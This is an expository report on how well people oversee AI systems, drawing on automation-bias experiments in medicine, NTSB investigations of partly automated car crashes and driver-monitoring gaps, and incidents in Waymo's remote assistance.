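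Expertise may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI markings. Among the scans on which the AI had placed false markings, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. There were only 30 ratings per experience level, so this is weak evidence that knowing how blood vessels normally vary makes a false marking easy to dismiss.

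### The heart-sound experiment of 2026

In the mammography experiment, the system's error rate stayed the same throughout the test, but overseers in a hospital may have to notice that a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors.

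Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half of the recordings were abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

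A randomly chosen half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half went through a *cognitive forcing* procedure, which makes people form their own view, usually before they see the machine's answer. They classified the sound on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The cognitive forcing group's unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the participants had not become worse at listening. In the last three blocks, the answers people gave with the AI were less accurate than those unaided answers.

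The people who relied too much on the AI when it was faulty also relied on it too little when it was working well. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, nine points more than people scored with its help. They must therefore have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. The system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong, but average trust in it fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

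Cognitive forcing, which had people form their own view before seeing the recommendation, did not help. In the last block, these people were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The difference is about one recording in ten per person and less than twice its standard error, so it does not establish that the procedure does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely in this setting.

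Self-doubt may be the reason. In the cognitive forcing group, doctors' confidence in their first, unaided answer had clearly dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI clearly dropped only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to question their own hearing before they questioned the AI. If so, a person needs both an independent opinion and a reason to believe it when the machine disagrees.

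The experiment has several limits. Participants worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and over a third had not yet qualified, although experience made no difference to the results. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. Because the pictures were mismatched, we can't tell whether participants in the last block were reacting to bad advice or to a confusing display. In practice, malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent and doctors are busier, which would probably make the errors harder to catch. But a doctor who can examine the patient also has evidence that these participants lacked.

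### Own judgement first

Cognitive forcing has worked elsewhere. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed results from 218. The trainees read descriptions of classroom problems, then chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. For two of the three groups, half of the AI recommendations agreed with a panel of experts and half contained a plausible mistake.

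When the advice was misleading, trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing it chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the advice was good, the two groups scored nearly the same (65.2% and 66.2%).

At face value, judging first gains 16 points when the advice is wrong and loses one when it is right, so it helps overall unless the advice is right more than about 94% of the time. But Yan's statistical range for the loss extends to roughly 12 points, and with a loss that large, judging first would help overall only if the advice were right less than about 57% of the time. Yan also did not register the analysis plan publicly in advance, and a single panel decided which answers were "right".

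The trainees could reread the written evidence and compare it with both their own reason and the AI's. The doctors could replay a heart sound, but the AI told them only "normal" or "abnormal" and gave no reason for them to check. Forming a view first may work best when people can then resolve a disagreement with the AI, though neither experiment tested this explanation. Forming a view first also takes effort, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes in summarising earlier work, and people are likely to skip it on a busy shift.

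### Explanations

Explanations have often increased people's agreement with the machine, or their confidence, without making them better at spotting its errors, though an explanation should help an overseer do that by exposing bad reasoning.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) studied clinicians choosing antidepressants. They chose correctly 35.7% of the time with no recommendation, but only 26.2% of the time when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation listing the patient features behind it. Explanations attached to correct recommendations had no measurable effect on accuracy.

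In two medical imaging experiments, AI support made clinicians more accurate, but adding explanations brought no statistically significant further gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, who were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced that prediction.

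In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode stayed about the same, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. By these figures, accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, entirely because people followed the AI more often. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice, divided by the rate at which they overrode right advice (w/r), rose only from 1.3 to 1.5. For a system this accurate, the ratio must be above 3 for a human check to be worth having.

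The same experiment tested another kind of openness by showing some participants the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the written specifications, as well as its overall advice. When the two verdicts agreed, people took this as confirmation. They followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Seeing the verdicts disagree, which could have served as a warning, did not change how people used the advice.

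Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described the system and added no evidence about the car. A better explanation would point to something the person can check. If a triage tool bases a high score on a pulse of 180, the nurse can take the pulse again. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers some support for this idea, citing research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showing that explanations of where and why an AI might fail help people more than generic accounts of its reasoning. But the evidence also has to be good. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites work in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also work in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer poorly.

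### Displayed uncertainty

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that, after the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output. A radiologist who sees "55%" has more reason to look again than one who sees only a category.

Some experiments suggest that changing what people see can help. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research from 2020 in which an AI that displayed its confidence improved diagnostic accuracy more than one that did not. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions.

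Other experiments found that displaying uncertainty changed behaviour without improving decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Each person saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, highlights on uncertain words, or no uncertainty at all. No display reliably improved accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step were meant to encourage checking but partly replaced it, leading people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided.

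Showing uncertainty can also lower people's confidence for no good reason. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants felt less confident when a staffing forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

Two conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. The displayed confidence must be low when the machine is wrong, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models often stay overconfident in wrong answers. The person must also be able to do better than the machine on cases where its confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the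 AI. A lender could check the second condition before building anything by comparing how its officers and the model perform on past applications where the model's confidence is low.

### Deliberate delay

Holding back the machine's answer gives people time to look at the case first. This approach is closely related to cognitive forcing, and some versions let people decide whether to see the answer.

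*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice to people deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In one version, people could ask for the advice, and in another it appeared only if their own answer disagreed with the AI's. None of the versions that delayed the advice improved overall accuracy compared with showing it immediately.

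People who asked for the AI's advice were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, than people who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who did not ask avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed some of its good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Delay is also impossible in some jobs, such as driving, where a person has to respond to a braking system at once.

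### Training with known errors

General warnings that AI makes mistakes do not seem to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's ordinary suggestions, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

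People can also be trained on examples of the machine's actual errors, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's decisions to accept an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which in effect trained participants to trust the tool too much. A hospital could instead start new staff on cases that include the tool's typical mistakes and show them the right answers afterwards.

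It is hard to decide how many mistakes to include in the practice set. Staff learn that checking is pointless if there are none, but they may learn to reject good advice if half of the set is wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* similarly warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

### Feedback on past overrides

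The outcomes overseers see are often not a fair test of the machine, so learning how their past decisions turned out may not help them work out when to trust it.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. After each decision, the physicians immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

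The 105 physicians in the first experiment did not discover that the labels were wrong, even with 60 rounds of feedback. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment the drug did nothing, and the physicians did not realise that either.

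The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because fewer of the others received the drug. A physician who remembered more recoveries in the first group would be right, but would be wrong to conclude that the labels were accurate. A summary that compared only treated patients would have shown a recovery rate of about 70% in both groups.

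Vinas and colleagues tested feedback on treatment outcomes, not on overrides specifically, but overrides have the same problem. If someone overrides the machine to refuse a loan, for example, there is no repayment record to show whether the refusal was right. Feedback on individual outcomes can therefore reinforce a mistake, so useful feedback has to compare similar cases that people decided differently. Most organisations would have to collect such cases deliberately.

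### Why a clinical trial found a benefit

The heart-sound results seem to conflict with a more encouraging trial from the same year. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the senior authors) studied 70 US doctors who worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Each doctor used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on the differences. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other answered first. Graders marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

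Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases and web searches. The two orders did not differ significantly overall. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the doctors who used it. Its median was roughly 90%, which is the figure in the abstract. The 75% was the average of the first answers given by doctors in the second-opinion group, not the score of a separate control group, so part of that group's improvement could come from taking a second look at the case.

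The results probably differ mainly because the quality of the advice differed. The AI in this trial usually gave better answers than the doctors, so they could improve by moving towards its answers even if they couldn't spot its errors. Someone who copied everything it wrote would have averaged about 87%. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right in only half of the 40 cases overall, and agreeing with it became a worse strategy with every block. That experiment therefore tested whether doctors can protect patients from bad advice, whereas the trial shows that they can benefit from good advice. Even with a good AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of second-opinion cases after the doctor consulted it, although they rose in 36%.

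The form of the advice may also matter. In an earlier trial, Goh and colleagues gave doctors ordinary GPT-4 for the same written cases. Sánchez reports that the doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the structured comparison, which let doctors see the evidence for and against each diagnosis and check it against the case notes. That is plausible, but the two trials ran at different times, and 32% of the doctors in the earlier one had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the later one. A trial would have to randomise doctors between the two versions to show whether the structured comparison made the difference.

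Having people judge before seeing the machine's answer did not produce better answers in either experiment. In the clinical trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first. One possible cause is that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's. When the AI received them along with the case, its list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, against 3% without them. A designer who wants independent opinions from the person and the machine therefore has to hide each one's answer from the other.

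### What a designer can take from laboratory studies

Laboratory studies are good at exposing false assumptions. Given the heart-sound experiment, hospitals should not count on doctors to notice when a tool has deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor tools for this themselves, since they can compare thousands of cases while each doctor sees only a few. Likewise, designers who add explanations to reveal errors should expect to have to show that the explanations do so.

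The experiments don't show how large an effect would be in a particular workplace. Participants typically received wrong advice in a quarter to a half of cases, worked on tasks with no consequences, and had used the system for only minutes or hours. Staff who see one error a week may check less carefully than these participants, or more carefully because a patient could die.

A machine can do more good than harm even when people have a strong tendency to follow its wrong advice. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial that randomised over 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. Radiologists can be misled by a wrong suggestion and still find more cancers overall if the suggestions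 are usually right and the AI points to places they would have missed.

The evidence does not yet favour one order for every task. Asking people to judge before they see the machine's answer is easiest to defend where wrong advice is common or especially harmful, and where staff have time and can go back to the evidence when they disagree with the machine. Showing the machine's answer first may be better where the machine is clearly more accurate than staff and its typical errors are minor.

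Designers therefore have to test their own screens with their own staff, and record the results separately for right and wrong advice. A hospital needs nearly 400 wrong recommendations with each version of a screen to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 50%. If the tool is right 95% of the time, that means over 7,500 ordinary cases per version. The hospital could instead plant errors, as the laboratories do, but staff who know about this may look harder than they would on a normal day.

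## What goes wrong when a driving system relies on human help?

A driver who doubts what the car is doing has a few seconds at most to act, while a doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a heart sound can replay the recording. At motorway speed, the car travels about 30 metres each second. Partly automated cars (SAE Level 2) depend on a driver who watches the whole time and steps in unprompted, but crash investigators keep finding that drivers had stopped watching. Driverless taxis depend on office staff who respond to the cars' requests for help. These staff are paying attention, but they can give a wrong answer, or a late one when hundreds of cars need help at once.

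### The time a takeover needs

A takeover begins when the driver notices that something is wrong. The driver then has to look at the road, work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and get hands and feet to the controls, although some of these steps overlap. A Level 3 system starts this process with an alert, but a Level 2 system may give none, because a car cannot warn about a hazard that its sensors have missed.

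A car travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) covers 150 metres during a 5-second takeover before it begins to slow. If braking then slows it by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable assumption for a dry road, it needs another 64 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start reacting more than 210 metres before the obstacle.

A driver's fast response to an alert is weak evidence of how soon he will understand the road ahead, because moving the hands takes less time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recovered one driver's data for *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). His Ford twice displayed an alert to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within 2 seconds both times. No more than about 15 minutes later, he drove into a stationary car without braking or steering.

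The intervals built into the same model's warnings show how far a car can travel before an inattentive driver gets any prompt.

| Event | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hands return to the wheel after a visual alert | Within 2 s | Up to 60 m |
| First alert for looking away from the road | 5 s | 150 m |
| First sound, if that alert was only visual | 8 s | 240 m |
| First alert for hands off the wheel, in the mode that requires them | 15 s | 450 m |

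### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed, and on mapped motorways it lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E using it at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars at 72 mph and killed both drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered away. Moments before each crash, the vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved round the obstacle, so the Ford driver may have seen it only briefly.

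Ford's cruise control has a known weakness with stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden, needless braking, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car. Automatic emergency braking still works at that speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach the confidence needed to brake in conditions like these. In effect, Ford accepted more false negatives to get fewer false positives and relied on the driver to notice what the car missed. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule, so a driver who had seen the car slow for moving traffic had little reason to expect that it would not slow for a stopped vehicle.

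NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as driver distraction, likely by the navigation display, stemming from overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia crash looks more like a case of drunk driving, though BlueCruise permitted the driver's speed. The driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. BlueCruise could run without the car's feature for reading speed limits, and that feature let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. NTSB counted the poor integration of the two systems as a contributing cause. It also found that at the 45 mph limit, the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or soften the impact.

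NTSB completed its investigation in March 2026. Among other changes, it recommended that Ford keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers could turn it off. NTSB cannot order changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, can order recalls. NHTSA moved its own BlueCruise investigation to the more detailed "engineering analysis" stage in January 2025, listing four crashes and three deaths. In June 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asked Ford for more information about the system.

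### The Tesla investigations

The NTSB listed overreliance on automation among the probable causes in every one of its earlier investigations of a partly automated car. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla driver had been playing a game on his phone.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving also needs constant supervision, despite its name. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas equipped with it. The regulator had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Supervising a car as it approaches a red light is hard because the driver has to judge whether it will brake late or not at all, and by the time this is clear there may be no room left to stop.

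A driver can also cause harm by intervening. Campbell (2026) reported such a case in July 2026 in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. A month earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation into a Model 3 that hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving assistance system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

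Investigators need recorded data to check statements like that, but US rules do not require carmakers to record how partial automation was operating. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the BlueCruise data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Because of such gaps, NTSB thinks the national count of these crashes is probably incomplete. In 2017 it asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems on, and in 2026 it closed that recommendation as unmet. Without those mileage figures, nobody can tell from crash reports whether people supervising these systems crash more or less often than people driving without them.

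### What driver monitoring catches

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring what they do and warning them in stages. In the two Fords, a camera on the steering column estimated where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, the car showed a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, the car added continuous sound, then vibration, and finally braked to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it could not detect the lane markings.

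A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the 5-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 without triggering an alert. In his last 5 seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the navigation screen for a total of 4 seconds, in looks of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds that alternated with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

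The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He must have looked at the road at least briefly each time, because the car never reached the braking stage. But he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere. The alerts could make him look at the road for a moment, but the system didn't check whether he kept looking.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds before the crash. An image showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had a man sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held there, the system classified his gaze as on the road. The system was not designed to detect drunkenness either.

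A better monitor would add up short glances away from the road over a longer period. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already requires this for its top safety rating, and the NTSB has recommended it to Ford. Such a monitor would probably have caught the San Antonio driver. It is much harder to detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Crash reports give a one-sided picture of monitoring because they leave out drivers who looked up after an alert and braked in time.

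At the last stage, when the driver has ignored every warning, a Ford may stop in a motorway lane. This is dangerous because the cruise control in another Ford travelling above 65 mph will not slow down for a stationary car.

### How remote assistance works

When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a pool of remote agents. An agent looks at the scene, answers, and is then free to help another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents do not drive the cars and that the software can reject their suggestions. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

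These agents do not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which is the supervising driver's main problem. But they come to each scene without having seen what led up to it, and they usually spend only seconds on it.

### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop and wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

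The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Another car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The car's first response was correct, and the human agent's answer led it to change that response. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent answered "No". The prompt may have contributed because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent who could not make out the signals might also have answered "No". Seeing other drivers pass the bus could also have made the agent think the stop was unnecessary.

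The case is one of a series, and remote agents may have had no part in many of the others. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses after slowing or stopping. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

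### What the operators disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency of remote help "varies" at Aurora, a driverless truck company. In the same set of letters, Waymo argued that the raw number of requests means little because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent replies. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would have avoided the problem, and Waymo treated it as a trade secret too. Motional answered in part, saying that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in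 2022 to about 6% now. This shows that the reasons for requests have changed, but not whether requests have become less frequent.

The companies were more open about transmission delay.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
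| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk, citing research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That finding applies less to remote advice. At a city speed of 13 metres a second, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it but much less to someone telling a stopped car whether a road is closed. Waymo said the whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds", so most of the wait comes from the person. Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely, as a last resort and at up to 10 mph, and it gave no delay figures.

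About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented risk and asks whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence. Foreign agents may well know local road rules less thoroughly, although Waymo says it trains them in those rules. But the Austin agent was working in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that error.

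All seven companies also said that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The claim is easiest to believe when the car can check the advice against its sensors. For example, Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, the agent told the car something it had been unable to determine itself. The road ahead may have been physically clear, so a check for collisions would not necessarily have found a problem with the advice.

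### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

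The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's emergency hotline was slow to answer, which kept people who were trying to clear the streets waiting. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

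Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered three explanations for the stalled cars: they had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected every suggestion the agents made, or the company had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports a queueing problem but does not rule out the others. Smith also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other. When this happens, answering requests in order of arrival can waste an agent's time on a car that is still blocked.

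Smith argues that a car classed as Level 4 may be more accurately labelled Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane until someone answers, in a way that a human driver would not.

### Why average demand misleads

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a queue can form. It uses Waymo's figure of 70 agents for all the cities the company serves. The rest is assumed: there are 1,000 cars, each answer takes 30 seconds, and cars stand still until they get one.

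If each car requests help once every 30 minutes of driving on an ordinary day, about 33 requests arrive each minute, while 70 agents can answer 140. The cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van or a fallen branch, so the total stays fairly steady, and even 50 requests in one minute would be rare. A manager could reasonably conclude from these figures that the company has four times the staff it needs.

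Now the power fails, and each moving car sends a request every 3 minutes. With all 1,000 cars moving, that makes 333 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 193 a minute. The queue levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests, and it settles with about 420 cars moving, 70 getting an answer and 510 waiting. Each car then waits more than three and a half minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

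| Each car asks after | Agents | Answers per minute | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of driving | 70 | 33 | About 16 |
| 3 minutes | 70 | 140 | About 580 |
| 3 minutes | 140 | 280 | About 160 |
| 7 minutes | 70 | 133 | About 70 |

Two hours of this in a month would raise the monthly average only from 33 requests a minute to 34. The average hides the problem because one event makes every car send the same request. The requests are no longer independent, so a larger fleet doesn't even out demand.

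In the last two rows, doubling the staff helps, but cutting the cars' requests for help by more than half helps more and needs no extra people. Waymo chose a remedy of this kind, giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The drawback is that fewer people check what the cars do during an emergency, when conditions are furthest from normal. Someone could instead confirm once that a district has lost power and send that answer to every car there, but a mistake would also reach every car.

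### Police officers, road workers and other people outside

Some people who need to influence a driverless car have no screen and no connection to it. Police officers direct traffic with hand signals, and road crews put out cones. Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026 because its cars did not always respond properly to people like these.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there and the last instruction still applied, or slow down and look. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

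The other recall concerns cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it had no remedy ready when it announced the recall. California's motor vehicle department had already barred the cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. This operating limit was imposed after the fact, but it was sensible because road workers cannot be expected to know which vehicles will respond correctly to their cones.

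Cities can train their emergency crews, and Waymo says it has taught more than 25,000 first responders how to deal with its cars. Most passers-by and temporary road crews will have had no such training, so the car has to understand ordinary gestures, including confused ones.

### Waymo's crash record

Despite these problems, Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In its February 2026 letter to Markey, in the same collection as Aurora's, the company said that over 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. A later Waymo analysis of more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes. That figure also counts milder injuries, so the smaller reduction does not show that the cars got worse.

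Waymo made these comparisons itself, and the results depend on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and hours its cars drive. The difference is large enough that a modest mismatch would not remove it. The comparisons cover the whole service, including the effects of remote agents' good and bad decisions, so they measure the joint performance of people and software. Replacing the cars with ordinary human drivers because of the Austin case could easily injure more people.

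But crash statistics leave out other kinds of harm. The Waymo that passed the Austin school bus hit nobody, so it is not in the injury count, and neither is a car that only holds up an ambulance. Regulators have to count school bus violations and blocked emergency vehicles separately. It is also unclear from the good average whether remote assistance contributes to safety, because Waymo has not published a comparison of its cars with and without it.

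### Designing the request for help

A request for help should specify what the car will do if no answer comes. The right default depends on where the car is. A car beside a loading school bus can wait until the stop arms fold. A car stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out blocks the road, so after a short wait it should treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if it can do so safely, or otherwise pull over out of the traffic. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. That is a good rule as long as there is somewhere to pull off and the company has tested what happens when many trucks do it at once.

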